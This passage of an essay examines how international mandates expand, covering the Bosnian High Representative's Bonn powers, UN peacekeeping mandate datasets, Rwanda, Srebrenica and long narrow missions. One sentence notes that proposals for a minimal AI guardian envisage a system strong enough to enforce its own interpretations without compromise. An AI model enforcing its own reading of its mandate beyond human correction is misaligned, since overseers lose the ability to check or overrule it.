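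The property laws are the best evidence that imposing decisions could work. In 1999 Wolfgang Petritsch, Westendorp's successor, imposed a package of laws that gave pre-war owners and tenants a usable right to reclaim their homes, and he and his successors removed local officials who refused to apply it. By the mid-2000s, the authorities had handed back about 200,000 homes. This did not undo the ethnic separation, because many owners sold their homes and stayed where they had resettled. But it is hard to believe that the parties whose supporters occupied these homes would have passed such laws on their own. Petritsch also imposed the laws that created a state border police and a state court, both of which still exist.

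Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin made the best-known case against the High Representative's powers in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), an essay in the Journal of Democracy. They compared him to a British governor in colonial India, an outsider sure of his good intentions, with unlimited legal authority over people who could not remove him. They argued that the emergency powers had remained in force after the emergency ended, and that outsiders were setting Bosnia's agenda, imposing it, punishing those who disagreed and calling the result democratisation.

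The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reached a milder conclusion in a March 2005 opinion. It accepted that the powers had helped after the war, but thought they became harder to defend with every year of peace. It objected especially to removing officials without a fair hearing or an appeal. It recommended phasing out the powers and, in the meantime, having an independent panel of lawyers review the decisions.

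The Commission also warned that each law the High Representative imposes gives politicians another reason not to pass the next one themselves. A Serb, Croat or Bosniak leader who makes a painful compromise may lose the next election. If the High Representative will impose the compromise anyway, the leader can denounce it, keep their voters and still get the new law.

If this were the main cause of Bosnia's deadlock, politicians should have started to compromise once the High Representative stopped deciding for them. They mostly didn't. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, who took over from Ashdown in 2006, set out to use the powers sparingly, and Valentin Inzko, who held the post from 2009 to 2021, hardly used them for most of the 2010s. Reform slowed and nationalist rhetoric got worse. This counts against the strong form of the argument, though not decisively. The High Representative remained in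 Sarajevo with his powers intact, so leaders could still hope that he would step in. The United States and the EU had also become less attentive to Bosnia.

Both sides may be right, but about different years. The property laws dealt with a clear injustice that local politics could not fix, and they had to be imposed only once. Using the same power twenty years later to redesign election rules is much harder to justify. The Bonn conclusions do not distinguish between the two uses, and only the person holding the power had the authority to do so.

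### Nobody to appeal to

Every official has to interpret instructions, and a High Representative who needed permission each time he did so would have been useless. The trouble in Bosnia came from also giving him the final say on what his mandate meant.

Kalinić, the speaker whom Ashdown had removed, and Milorad Bilbija, another dismissed official, went to Bosnia's constitutional court, where three of the nine judges are foreigners. In July 2006 the court found that Bosnia had violated their right to an effective remedy, because they had nowhere to challenge their removal. It did not reinstate them, but it told the state to find a solution.

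In March 2007 Schwarz-Schilling responded with an order requiring Bosnian courts to reject any case that challenged a High Representative's decision, unless the High Representative agreed to it in advance. Under the order, any attempt to set up a domestic body to review such decisions would count as an attempt to undermine the peace agreement. Schwarz-Schilling had wanted to use the powers less than any other High Representative, so a hunger for power is a poor explanation. His office argued that a domestic court could not judge an international mandate. That position is legally respectable, but no international court was available either. In October 2007 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints from other dismissed officials, because it held that the UN was ultimately responsible for the High Representative's acts and that the court had no jurisdiction over the UN.

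Bosnian courts had retained one check on the High Representative. Since 2000 the constitutional court had reviewed imposed laws as if Bosnia's parliament had passed them. It could strike down a law for violating the constitution, but it could not review whether the High Representative had the authority to impose it.

The Dodik case took self-interpretation a step further. By the 2020s Dodik, whom Westendorp had protected in 1999, was president of Republika Srpska and the High Representative's fiercest opponent. In July 2023 Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who had become High Representative in 2021, annulled two laws passed by Republika Srpska's assembly, one of which would have stopped the official publication of his decisions. He also amended Bosnia's criminal code to make defying a High Representative's decision a crime. Dodik signed the annulled laws anyway. On 26 February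 2025 Bosnia's state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years, as Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts. An appeals panel upheld the verdict that August, and he lost the presidency.

Dodik had openly set out to disable a constitutional order that Republika Srpska had accepted at Dayton, and Bosnian judges convicted him after a trial, which Kalinić did not get. But the conviction relied on the authority of a coordinator who had interpreted his role as including legislation and then used that power to make it a crime to disobey him.

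High Representatives had no troops of their own, so in practice they were restrained by their need for other people to act on their decisions. When Miroslav Lajčák tried in October 2007 to change the voting rules in Bosnia's government, Serb politicians threatened to walk out of state institutions, the prime minister resigned, and Lajčák settled for a softened version. Proposals for a minimal AI guardian describe one strong enough to enforce its own interpretations, so it would not have to make such compromises.

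### Closing the office

In June 2006 the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council announced that the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia would close on 30 June 2007. In February 2007 it postponed the closure by a year. In February 2008 it replaced the deadline with five objectives and two conditions to be met before closure, known as "5+2".

Three of the objectives are fairly concrete: dividing state property between the levels of government, doing the same for military property, and completing an arbitration award on the disputed district of Brčko. The other two, fiscal sustainability and an entrenched rule of law, are states of affairs, though the Board attached some specific steps to them. There were also two conditions. The first was that Bosnia sign an agreement on closer ties with the EU, which it did in June 2008. The second was that the Board itself positively assess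 Bosnia's compliance with the peace agreement. The Board could therefore find that Bosnia had done everything else on the list and still keep the office open.

There were good reasons to drop the fixed date. Police reform had stalled, Kosovo had declared independence earlier that month, and Dodik was talking about a referendum on secession. An obstructive politician who knows the closing date can wait for it, whereas conditions for closing are supposed to reward cooperation.

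They also let anyone who can block a condition keep the office open. Settling the property dispute requires agreement between people who disagree about the office. Republika Srpska's leaders want it closed but claim much of the property for their entity. Many Bosniak politicians see the office as protection against secession, so they lose little by waiting. Nearly two decades later, the dispute is still unresolved, and Schmidt raised it again in May 2026 in OHR's *High Representative's Address to the United Nations Security Council* (2026).

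In July 2021, Russia and China tried to restore a fixed closing date with a draft Security Council resolution to shut the office within a year. Only those two voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained. The office stayed open because it had never needed a vote to continue.

### The office in 2026

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, days before he addressed the Security Council. The UN meeting record, *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says*, notes that the PIC's Steering Board, not the Council, had appointed him. Russia had disputed his legitimacy for that reason since 2021. When António Guterres forwarded an earlier report to the Council, his *Letter dated 1 May 2025 from the Secretary-General* added that not all Council members acknowledged the High Representative.

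The Steering Board met in Sarajevo in early June but failed to agree on a new High Representative, according to Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026). Spahic (2026) reported in *Europe and US clash over name* that the United States insisted on an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, backed by Italy and some non-European members, while other European governments resisted.

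On 30 June a senior American diplomat, Louis Crishock, became acting High Representative, and was to serve for 15 days (*US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy*, AFP via BSS, 2026). Milojević points out in *Privremeni šef OHR-a kao simbol dubljih podjela Zapada o BiH* that the Dayton agreement does not provide for this arrangement. On 14 July the Steering Board's ambassadors noted, without objection, that he would stay until they agreed on a High Representative, according to Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026). He was still acting at the end of October, so a 15-day appointment had lasted four months with no new text beyond a press statement.

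Washington and Brussels both say they want the office to close. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, confirmed this in Sarajevo, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). The European Commission had already said in 2019 that such extensive international supervision was incompatible in principle with Bosnia's sovereignty. But supporting closure doesn't settle when it should happen. Katić's *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* describes how ministers from France, Germany and Britain visited Bosnia in June to argue for keeping the office's full role and its Bonn powers for now, while Washington wanted Bosnians to rely on domestic politics. Crishock said in July that the office was certainly staying and could still intervene (Jutarnji list, *Američki diplomat Crishock*, 2026).

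In October Crishock sent the UN his first half-yearly report. He warned that policies pursued from Republika Srpska could lead to Bosnia's de facto dissolution, according to Sarajevo Times' *Crishock in UN Report* (2026). Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH* adds that he was referring to how the entity's authorities bypass state institutions and build parallel legal arrangements. The danger is real, since the entity's assembly passed laws barring the state's police and prosecutors from its territory after Dodik's conviction in February 2025, though it repealed them in October 2025. But the office that assesses this threat also stays open because of it. Its staff can be honest and still tend to see the risks of leaving more clearly than the risks of staying, because their job is to prevent Bosnia's collapse.

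Two proposals from the same month would separate these roles. Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, suggested appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). RTRS, Republika Srpska's public broadcaster, reported in *УН* (2026) that the Security Council could propose an independent review of the office's remaining functions and of progress on the conditions for closure. A deadline would stop the office from deciding how long it stays, but it would bring back the problem of politicians who wait. Independent reviewers could judge the conditions without a stake in the answer, if the governments on the Steering Board agreed to be bound by their findings.

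## How often do mandates expand, and what does staying narrow cost?

The missions in Somalia, the Congo, Libya, South Sudan and Bosnia are a poor guide to how often mandates expand, because they are famous largely for having expanded. Missions that do a small job and then end rarely get a parliamentary inquiry. A fair estimate has to start from a list of missions that includes them.

### Counting mandates

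*What is in a Mandate?* (Hellmüller, Tan and Bara, 2023) records which of 41 tasks, from clearing mines to reforming prisons, each UN mission's mandate contained in each year. It covers 113 missions that the UN created, or whose mandates it changed, between 1991 and 2020: 54 peacekeeping operations, 50 political missions and nine special envoys or advisers. A second person coded every mission again as a check.

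More than 60 per cent of the missions had no change of mandate after the year they began. At the other extreme, MONUC, the mission the UN sent to the Congo in 1999, received new tasks in seven of its 11 years.

Formal growth in tasks is therefore less common than the famous cases suggest. But the figure leaves out all other growth, such as the wells that American troops dug in Somalia, or a mission that kept the same tasks and stayed for thirty years. It also treats successive missions in one country as separate. In Burundi, the UN closed a small political office as security got worse, sent a peacekeeping force under Chapter VII, and later replaced that force with another political mission. Burundians saw the UN's role grow and then shrink, but these were formally three missions. UNOSOM II in Somalia was also legally a new mission, so the enlargement of March 1993 would count as the start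 of a mission rather than the expansion of one.

The list also omits missions that began before 1991 and kept the same mandate afterwards, probably including some of the most stable ones. An unchanged mandate is not always a sign of restraint, because every change needs approval, usually from the Security Council. Hellmüller and colleagues observe that this can make missions slow to react when conditions change.

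More than half of the 113 were political missions or envoys, which usually have no combat troops. Large peacekeeping operations in civil wars seem to change more often. *Introducing the Peacekeeping Mandates (PEMA) Dataset* (Di Salvatore, Lundgren and colleagues, 2021) codes 365 Council resolutions on 27 peacekeeping operations in Africa. It reports that most operations go through several stages, often starting with monitoring, expanding to support a political transition, and switching to training and advice before they leave. Some growth and some later shrinkage look normal for missions like these.

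Hellmüller and colleagues also score how ambitious each mission was. They call a task minimalist if it mainly aims to stop violence, such as monitoring a ceasefire. A moderate task also aims to improve governance, such as helping to run an election, and a maximalist task addresses the roots of a conflict, such as reforming the courts. They class the protection of civilians as moderate. The three kinds of task have weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the score is the total weight divided by the number of tasks:

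score = (1 × minimalist tasks + 2 × moderate tasks + 3 × maximalist tasks) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a mission has six minimalist tasks, three moderate ones and one maximalist one, weighted 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Its score is the average weight, (6 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 1.5. A score of exactly 1 is minimalist and a score above 2 is maximalist, so this mission is moderate. On this scale, 45 of the real missions were maximalist, 36 moderate and 30 minimalist.

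The score is an average, so it describes the mix of tasks but not their number. Measuring expansion also requires counting the tasks. If the Council gave the imaginary mission five more minimalist tasks, its workload would rise by half but its score would fall to 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3.

### Growth from one mission to the next

The number of tasks rose most between one generation of missions and the next. According to Hellmüller and colleagues, missions averaged seven tasks in the 1990s, 12 in the 2000s and nine in the 2010s. The rise is steeper among the African operations that Di Salvatore and colleagues studied. The five oldest started with an average of 5.8 tasks, and five from the 2010s started with 20.8. The two teams' figures for the 2010s probably differ because Hellmüller and colleagues included envoys with only a few tasks, while Di Salvatore and colleagues looked only at peacekeeping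 operations in Africa, where the Council has sent many of its most ambitious missions.

Part of the increase comes from the Council's more detailed wording. It once asked for "security sector reform" but later listed army reform and police reform separately. Di Salvatore and colleagues allow for this by counting the older phrase as both. They still find that mandates widened, because tasks such as reconciliation and economic development were missing from the earliest mandates and appeared in most of those written after 2000.

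The Council asked for some twenty tasks on the first day, so this is not mission creep in the usual sense. A rule against changing a mission's mandate would not have prevented this expansion, because each new mission could begin with a longer list of tasks than the last.

The mandate in the Congo also grew within a mission. Di Salvatore and colleagues divide the history of MONUC and its successor, MONUSCO, into six phases. MONUC began as a small liaison team that helped observe a ceasefire. It took on disarmament and reconciliation in 2000, elections and support for the state in 2003, and offensive operations in 2004. In 2007 the Council dropped some tasks, such as legal reform, and added others. In 2016 it began to reduce the mandate.

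### How the protection clause changed

The Council also widened individual tasks by rewording them. It reused most of Sierra Leone's 1999 protection clause for the Congo in 2000, Liberia in 2003 and Côte d'Ivoire in 2004. The Liberian mandate listed protecting civilians last, after protecting the UN's own staff, buildings and equipment.

The wording then shifted from a permission to something that sounds much more like a duty. Gilder recounts that in 2000 the Council said MONUC "may take the necessary actions" to protect civilians, and in 2004 it told MONUC to "ensure" their protection.

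The Council later removed "imminent" from most of the larger mandates, which changed the work a good deal. According to a UN handbook that Gilder quotes, a mission "can and should take proactive and preventive action". To stop an attack at the planning stage, a mission has to find out who is planning it, so it needs patrols, informants and analysts.

The current UNMISS mandate, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2820 (2026)*, is a good example. The duty to protect applies to civilians "under threat of physical violence", with no mention of how near the threat must be. Peacekeepers are to act against anyone "credibly found to be preparing attacks", and to consider how technology could help them gather information. The section on protection also covers order in the former protection sites, sexual violence, mediation between communities, and safe movement around the capital and its airport.

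Peacekeepers' conduct changed less than their instructions. In 2014 the UN's internal oversight office found that they had intervened in only 20 per cent of the cases in which civilians in their area were under attack or in imminent danger. The UN's peacekeeping department replied that the office had emphasised military action too much and political solutions too little. That may be fair, but many of those civilians were no better protected under the broader mandate.

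### Cutting mandates back

On 28 March 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that UNMISS could not possibly carry out its 209 mandated tasks. Critics call these "Christmas tree" mandates because so many people add their favourite causes to them. Security Council Report's *Is Christmas Really Over?* quotes Guterres as declaring that "Christmas is over". His figure is not comparable with the datasets' 41 tasks, which are broad categories that can each contain many instructions. But the Council had cut the UNMISS mandate to four areas in 2014, and this had not kept the number of tasks small.

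The Council did not agree on general rules for writing shorter mandates. In November 2018 Côte d'Ivoire and the Netherlands circulated a draft resolution on the subject, but some permanent members were reluctant to set limits on themselves, and the draft had stalled by the end of the year.

The Security Council did shorten some mandates. In December 2022 it cut MONUSCO's by about a quarter. But *Prioritizing, Sequencing, and Streamlining UN Security Council Mandates* (2024), by the International Peace Institute, Stimson Center and Security Council Report, quotes one expert who said that streamlining had mostly meant "cutting down words in the resolution" and referring to earlier resolutions instead. Shortening a mandate this way leaves the mission's tasks unchanged and makes it harder for outsiders to learn what they are.

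The cut to UNMISS on 30 April 2026 was more substantive. The Council lowered the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 12,500, according to BSS's *UN extends South Sudan peacekeeping mission, but shrinks it* (2026). It also capped police at 2,101. The mission may still monitor and report on preparations for elections, but it lost its larger role in supporting them. According to the United Nations (2026), the American representative, whose government led the negotiations, wanted to get the mission "back to basics" and complained that the agreement that lets it operate had been violated 480 times in seven months.

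The cut was smaller than it looked because most of the positions it removed were unfilled. Only 8,989 uniformed personnel were in the country when the Council voted, and the United States had first proposed 7,000 troops, according to The Radio Community's *UN renews UNMISS mandate as South Sudan seeks role change* (2026). The new troop ceiling is the same as the one the Council set in May 2014, in the first months of the civil war.

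It also did not cut the mission because South Sudan had become safe. China, which abstained along with Russia, objected that the security situation was tense. The Congolese representative, speaking also for Liberia and Somalia, said that writing reports about elections could not replace helping to hold them. In November, Gbeho told the Council that fighting between the main parties to the peace agreement had generally declined, but that more people had been killed, injured or displaced so far that year (*Remarks by Anita Kiki Gbeho, Special Representative of the Secretary-General*, 2026). The lower ceiling probably did not cause the rise, because it was still above the number of peacekeepers deployed. But mandates evidently shrink for financial and political reasons, whether or not the danger has passed.

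Chen (2024), in *A New Vision for Peace Operations*, calls the effort to curtail Christmas tree mandates "quixotic", because conflicts have many causes and the pressures that lengthen mandates are built into the UN. Chen would keep the long list of tasks but have the mission do only some of them. Listing a task gives UN officials grounds to request money from member states' mandatory dues, and the mission can then pass the task and the money to another body. The mission would keep the jobs that need impartiality, such as observing ceasefires. UN agencies, which are usually in a country before a mission arrives and after it leaves, would take on slower work such as building institutions. There is a precedent in East Timor, where the UN's development and children's agencies did some of the last mission's work on the rule of law and gender.

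The argument about money is convincing. An expert at the 2024 workshop said UNMISS could find resources to deal with the effects of climate change on the conflict only after the Council mentioned those effects in the mission's 2021 mandate. Chen's plan would also make missions smaller and easier to close. But it would not reduce the UN's total role in a country, which is what matters to people who worry about outsiders governing them. Another expert at the workshop suggested treating a long mandate as a list of permitted tasks from which the mission can choose. Bosnia is a warning about that idea, since its High Representative also chose among broad powers, and nobody in the country could overrule him.

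### Rwanda, 1994

In Rwanda the Council deliberately gave a mission less to do than the parties had asked for. In August 1993 the government and the rebel Rwandese Patriotic Front signed a peace agreement that called for an international force to guarantee security across the country, find hidden weapons, help neutralise armed gangs and recover arms from civilians. A joint delegation asked for 4,260 troops. Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali proposed 2,548 and recommended that they help recover arms.

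On 5 October the Council created the mission, UNAMIR, but left the recovery of arms out of its mandate. UNAMIR was only to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within an area that the parties themselves would make secure from weapons. The 1999 report of an independent inquiry for the United Nations, led by former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, describes these choices. The Council voted two days after the battle in Mogadishu, and fear of another Somalia influenced the UN's decisions on Rwanda for months.

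In November 1993 UNAMIR's commander, Roméo Dallaire, sent headquarters draft rules that would have let his troops use force to stop executions and attacks on refugees. He never received a formal reply. On 11 January 1994 he reported that an informant in the Interahamwe, a Hutu militia, had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its contingent. The informant offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons, and Dallaire planned to raid it within 36 hours. Headquarters forbade the raid on the grounds that it went beyond the mandate.

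On 6 April somebody shot down the president's plane, and the genocide began within hours. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day, and Belgium withdrew its troops, as the militia had hoped. Some 2,000 people had taken refuge with Belgian soldiers at a school in Kigali. The Belgians left on 11 April, and Rwandan soldiers and militiamen killed most of the people sheltering there. On 21 April the Council voted to reduce UNAMIR to about 270 people. The killers murdered about 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in roughly 100 days.

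On 17 May the Council changed course and authorised 5,500 troops to help protect civilians at risk. More than two months later, when the genocide was over, UNAMIR had about 550 troops.

Carlsson said that the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and of the commitment needed to prevent genocide, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999). The events of May support this view, because a wider mandate achieved very little when governments would not send soldiers. In January, however, Dallaire had some troops and was willing to use them, and the mandate was the stated reason for stopping him. Nobody knows whether seizing one cache would have mattered, since there were other weapons in Kigali and many of the killers used machetes. But the militia had planned on UNAMIR being weak, and the refusal to let Dallaire act left that assumption untested.

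### Srebrenica, 1995

The UN promised Srebrenica more protection than it was prepared to provide. In March 1993 the French general Philippe Morillon, who commanded UN troops in Bosnia, visited the town, where Serb forces had trapped thousands of Bosniak refugees. He told the crowd that they were under UN protection, although the Security Council had not authorised this. On 16 April the Council partly backed his promise by declaring Srebrenica a safe area in resolution 819, as summarised in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35*. The Council soon added five more towns.

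In resolution 836 of June 1993, the Council asked UN troops to "deter attacks against the safe areas". It allowed them, "acting in self-defence", to use force in reply to bombardments and armed incursions, but did not tell them to defend the towns. UN commanders estimated that deterrence would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council approved only 7,600.

By July 1995 a Dutch battalion of a few hundred lightly armed soldiers was guarding Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces took the town on 11 July and killed 7,000 to 8,000 Muslim men and boys over the following days. In 2002 the Dutch government resigned after an inquiry blamed officials for giving the troops an impossible task (Macau Daily Times). At a conference described by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), former diplomats, officials and peacekeepers discussed the "frequently impractical" resolutions and how differently people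 in New York and in Bosnia had understood them.

The mandate was not solely to blame. *The Fall of Srebrenica and the Failure of U.N. Peacekeeping*, a report based on survivors' testimony, also faults the "craven decisions" of the UN's field commanders. Resolution 836 left room for air strikes, but the UN used very little air power before the town fell. A bolder commander could probably have read the resolution more broadly.

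Srebrenica therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about narrow mandates. The UN had expanded its promise of protection, first informally and then by resolution, without expanding the means to keep it, so people in the town had reason to think they were safer than they were. An April 1993 agreement also required the town's defenders to hand over their weapons, which made civilians even more dependent on the UN.

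Neither massacre shows that peacekeepers should govern. In both places they lacked the permission, the numbers or the will to stop killers, and they could have had all three without running courts or collecting taxes. A mandate can limit what a mission may decide while giving it broad permission to use force, as INTERFET's did in East Timor.

A broad mandate doesn't guarantee a rescue either. In July 2016, when UNMISS had one of the widest protection mandates in peacekeeping, South Sudanese government soldiers attacked a compound in Juba where aid workers lived. Gilder describes how UNMISS contingents turned down the aid workers' requests for help while the attackers committed sexual violence and acts amounting to torture. A private security firm brought out the last of the women the next morning.

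### Two quiet front lines

Some narrow missions have lasted for decades without a comparable disaster. UN peacekeepers went to Cyprus in March 1964 for an initial three months, after fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. They are still there, with fewer than a thousand soldiers and police. A force of roughly a thousand has watched the ceasefire between Israel and Syria on the Golan Heights since 1974. The Security Council renews that force's mandate every six months with little change to its tasks.

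A settled front line explains much of this. In both places, an organised army holds each side of a known line and has usually had good reason to stay there. Observers can see a violation and know whom to call. Each side has its own courts and police, so the UN does not have to supply them, and civilians can usually turn to someone other than the UN for protection.

Cyprus is fairly good evidence for this explanation, because the mission was present both before and after such a line ran across the whole island. In its first ten years, its troops were scattered among mixed towns and villages, and its mandate included helping to restore law and order. It could not prevent the war of 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the government in Athens. Since then it has mainly patrolled a buffer zone about 180 kilometres long, and there has been little fighting. Even so, it has taken on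 some administration. Thousands of people live or work in the zone, and the UN decides on requests to farm or build in parts of it.

The mandate on the Golan did not grow even when the ceasefire line became less settled. Syria's civil war reached the area, and in August 2014 fighters from an al-Qaeda affiliate captured 45 Fijian peacekeepers and released them two weeks later. The mission pulled back from many of its positions and returned gradually over the next few years. In December 2024, after the Syrian government fell, Israeli troops moved into the buffer zone, and the Council renewed the mission with the same mandate. A quiet front therefore cannot fully explain why the mandate stayed narrow. The mission's role came from an agreement between Israel and Syria, and the Council would have struggled to agree on a larger role.

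The UN force in southern Lebanon also watched a line with Israel, but on the Lebanese side it faced Hezbollah, an armed movement the government did not control. After the 2006 war, the Security Council raised the force's ceiling from about 2,000 troops to 15,000 and gave it more tasks.

The missions in Cyprus and the Golan did expand in duration. The Cyprus mission was meant to last three months and has lasted 62 years, and the Golan mission has lasted 52. They may also have helped prolong the disputes they watch. Chen notes that when a military intervention keeps things stable, political leaders have less incentive to reach a lasting settlement. Prolonging a dispute does real harm, though the harm is small compared with another war.

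A quiet front line is also weak evidence that the people behind it are safe. Rwanda's front line was quiet in early 1994, when UN observers monitored a demilitarised zone between the government's army and the rebels. Most of the killing in that year's genocide took place well away from the zone, in areas the government controlled.

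## Who drives expansion: the mission, its sponsors or the situation?

In the 2010s, new UN peacekeeping missions in Africa started with three or four times as many tasks as the earliest ones. UN officials may have wanted the extra work, governments on the Security Council may have wanted somebody to do it, or the wars may have been impossible to stop without it.

The three explanations make different predictions. If organisations drive their own expansion, we would expect officials to ask for more than their sponsors want to give, and to resist cuts when the sponsors lose interest. If sponsors drive it, we would expect new tasks to follow the priorities of powerful governments and disappear when those priorities change. If the situation drives it, we would expect missions that face the same problem to end up doing similar things, whoever staffs and pays for them, and to stop once the problem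 is gone.

Many cases fit more than one explanation. In Somalia, Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali was asking for disarmament ten days after the first American landing, the Council voted for it three months later, and the gunmen did threaten the food supply. Two studies that each cover many organisations help separate the causes, though neither settles the question.

### Officials with aims of their own

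Political scientists often approach this subject through principal-agent theory, which comes from economics. A client, for example, is a principal, and the lawyer who acts for them is an agent. The lawyer knows more about the law and may prefer a long case to a quick settlement. The client can't check everything, so they look for ways to keep the lawyer honest, such as a fixed fee or a second opinion. In peacekeeping, the principal is the Council, and the agent is the mission or the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, who plan and manage missions. On this view, mandates expand partly because supervision fails. Officials know more than governments do about conditions in the field, and they can use that advantage to get a wider role than the Council would otherwise have given them.

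That prediction depends on what officials want. Scholars of American government, beginning with William Niskanen, assumed that they want larger budgets and more territory for their agencies. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore objected that this assumption is hard to apply to international organisations. A lawyer has identifiable interests before any particular client arrives, but states create an international organisation and write its mission statement, so it isn't obvious where it would get separate interests. Many officials of NATO and of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe also opposed the expansion of their own organisations in the 1990s. The assumption also fits poorly with UNMISS, the mission in South Sudan, which did not ask for extra money to run its protection sites.

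Barnett and Finnemore's own explanation starts with authority. People defer to officials who apply impersonal rules and have expert knowledge, especially when those officials seem to have no agenda. UN peacekeepers therefore present themselves as neutral servants of the Security Council's resolutions, which gives them influence that governments did not grant them.

Officials can use this influence to define problems. "Security" once meant safety from invading armies. International officials helped widen it to cover human rights, poverty and the environment, and each addition gave outsiders a reason to involve themselves in more of a country's affairs. By the late 1990s, according to Barnett and Finnemore, the UN could not carry out a peacekeeping mission without promoting human rights. They see an "expansionary dynamic" in this. In one of their examples, police training led to work on courts,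 prisons and a legal code, a path that UNMIK was about to follow in Kosovo.

They also describe how an organisation's habits can defeat its purposes. The UN had learned how to hold elections and treated them as a sign of success, so it held some that its own officials thought premature. It sent soldiers trained to stand between two armies into civil wars, because those were the soldiers it had. After the Somalia mission, it arranged its conferences on the lessons learned so that nothing embarrassing could come out, according to Jarat Chopra, who later worked for the UN in East Timor.

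One of these habits, the "normalization of deviance", closely resembles de facto expansion. The term comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Officials make a small, carefully considered exception to a rule and repeat it until their successors don't know it was ever an exception. Barnett and Finnemore had the least evidence for this habit. They knew of no study of it in an international organisation, and their only example was the UN refugee agency, which gradually weakened its safeguards against sending refugees home too early.

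They chose their peacekeeping examples to show that such things happen, so the examples cannot establish how often. They also call the link between bureaucratic culture and failure "probabilistic, not deterministic". Several of the examples concern missions that did too little. Yasushi Akashi, a UN envoy who had avoided force with some success in Cambodia, took the same approach to Bosnia, where critics thought he should have used force to defend the safe areas. UN headquarters showed similar caution when it forbade Dallaire's weapons raid in Kigali. Officials with a strong culture may well act independently, but this will not always expand the mission.

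### Who writes the list of tasks?

Before the Council creates a mission, it usually asks the Secretariat for a report. UN officials visit the country and recommend the mission's size and tasks. A member of the Council, most often the United States, France or Britain, then drafts the resolution, and the Council can ignore any of the recommendations. Comparing the report with the resolution therefore shows roughly what officials and governments each wanted.

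Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021), in *Decorating the “Christmas Tree”*, compared these documents for 19 missions that the Council created between 1998 and 2014. The Secretariat recommended 238 tasks. The Council adopted 212 of them (89 per cent), dropped 26 and added 24 of its own. It changed the list for 17 of the 19 missions, but the total fell only from 238 to 236.

This result counts against the simple versions of both explanations. The Council should have cut far more tasks than it added if ambitious officials were pushing reluctant governments into larger missions, and added far more than it cut if governments were giving reluctant officials more work.

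The Council and the Secretariat disagreed mostly about which tasks to include. The Council dropped 12 per cent of the peacebuilding tasks that the Secretariat proposed, such as justice reform, and 6 per cent of the more traditional peacekeeping tasks. Peacebuilding is slow and expensive, and governments pay for it. The Council also twice added the protection of civilians when the Secretariat had not recommended it, although this task can require troops to fight. Some UN officials have disliked that trend. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of UN peacekeeping, insisted that peacekeepers were "not the SWAT team" for the world's bad neighbourhoods.

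The Council was also more likely to drop recommended tasks, and less likely to add new ones, when the United States drafted the resolution than when France did. The United States was then responsible for about 28 per cent of the cost of peacekeeping and France for less than 6 per cent, which probably explains the difference.

In Oksamytna and Lundgren's data, most of the new tasks that reached a mandate had first appeared in the Secretariat's report. The Secretariat proposed 26 tasks that had not appeared in any earlier mandate, and the Council accepted 20 of them, though it was somewhat suspicious of officials' new ideas. The Council added only about seven such tasks on its own initiative. Oksamytna and Lundgren conclude that the Council has been the main body responsible for the modern shape of peacekeeping, but their figures on new tasks do not clearly support this.

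A public report may not show what officials want, because the Secretariat can guess what the Council will accept and governments can pressure it before it publishes. Oksamytna and Lundgren reply that if disagreements between the Secretariat and the Council were only bad guesses, they would be spread evenly across the types of task, and they are not. This reply is rather weak, because officials might guess badly more often about controversial tasks. The Secretariat also kept proposing some tasks after the Council had rejected them, which is better evidence that its reports reflect what officials want. For example, the Council turned down help with early economic recovery in four of the nine cases where officials suggested it.

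The comparison also covers only each mission's first mandate, because later reports don't make clear whether a task that officials leave out should continue. It therefore shows who wrote the original list of tasks but not who added to it later. Officials and governments may also have agreed on 89 per cent of the recommended tasks because both were looking at the same ruined country, so the high rate of agreement supports an explanation based on the situation as much as one based on the mission or its sponsors.

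### Following the main sponsor

Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, studied what organisations do after their creation through their job advertisements. The method is useful because a formal mandate can stay the same for decades while staff take up quite different work. Liu collected 630,500 postings from 234 intergovernmental organisations between 2007 and 2024, hand-sorted 3,106 of them by subject, and used these to train a language model to sort the rest. This produced quarterly estimates of how much of each organisation's hiring went to health, trade, climate and other subjects.

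Liu used this record to study climate change and artificial intelligence, not peacekeeping. Both subjects became more prominent quite suddenly, climate change with the negotiations for the Paris Agreement in 2015 and AI with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu divided organisations that had not worked on the subject before by whether their main sponsor, the member with the largest economy, had begun to care more about it. Liu measured the sponsor's interest mostly by how often it mentioned the subject in its annual speech to the UN General Assembly.

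Hiring patterns change for many reasons, so Liu also needed a comparison group. For AI, this was 24 organisations whose work had little to do with the subject, such as an African bureau for animal health. If the climate share of hiring rises by 20 percentage points in the organisations under study and by 6 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect is the difference, 14 points. Liu found an effect of about that size for organisations whose main sponsor had given climate a higher priority, and no effect where the main sponsor had not. For AI, the estimated rise was 23.7 points, although this figure includes telecommunications because few postings were about AI alone.

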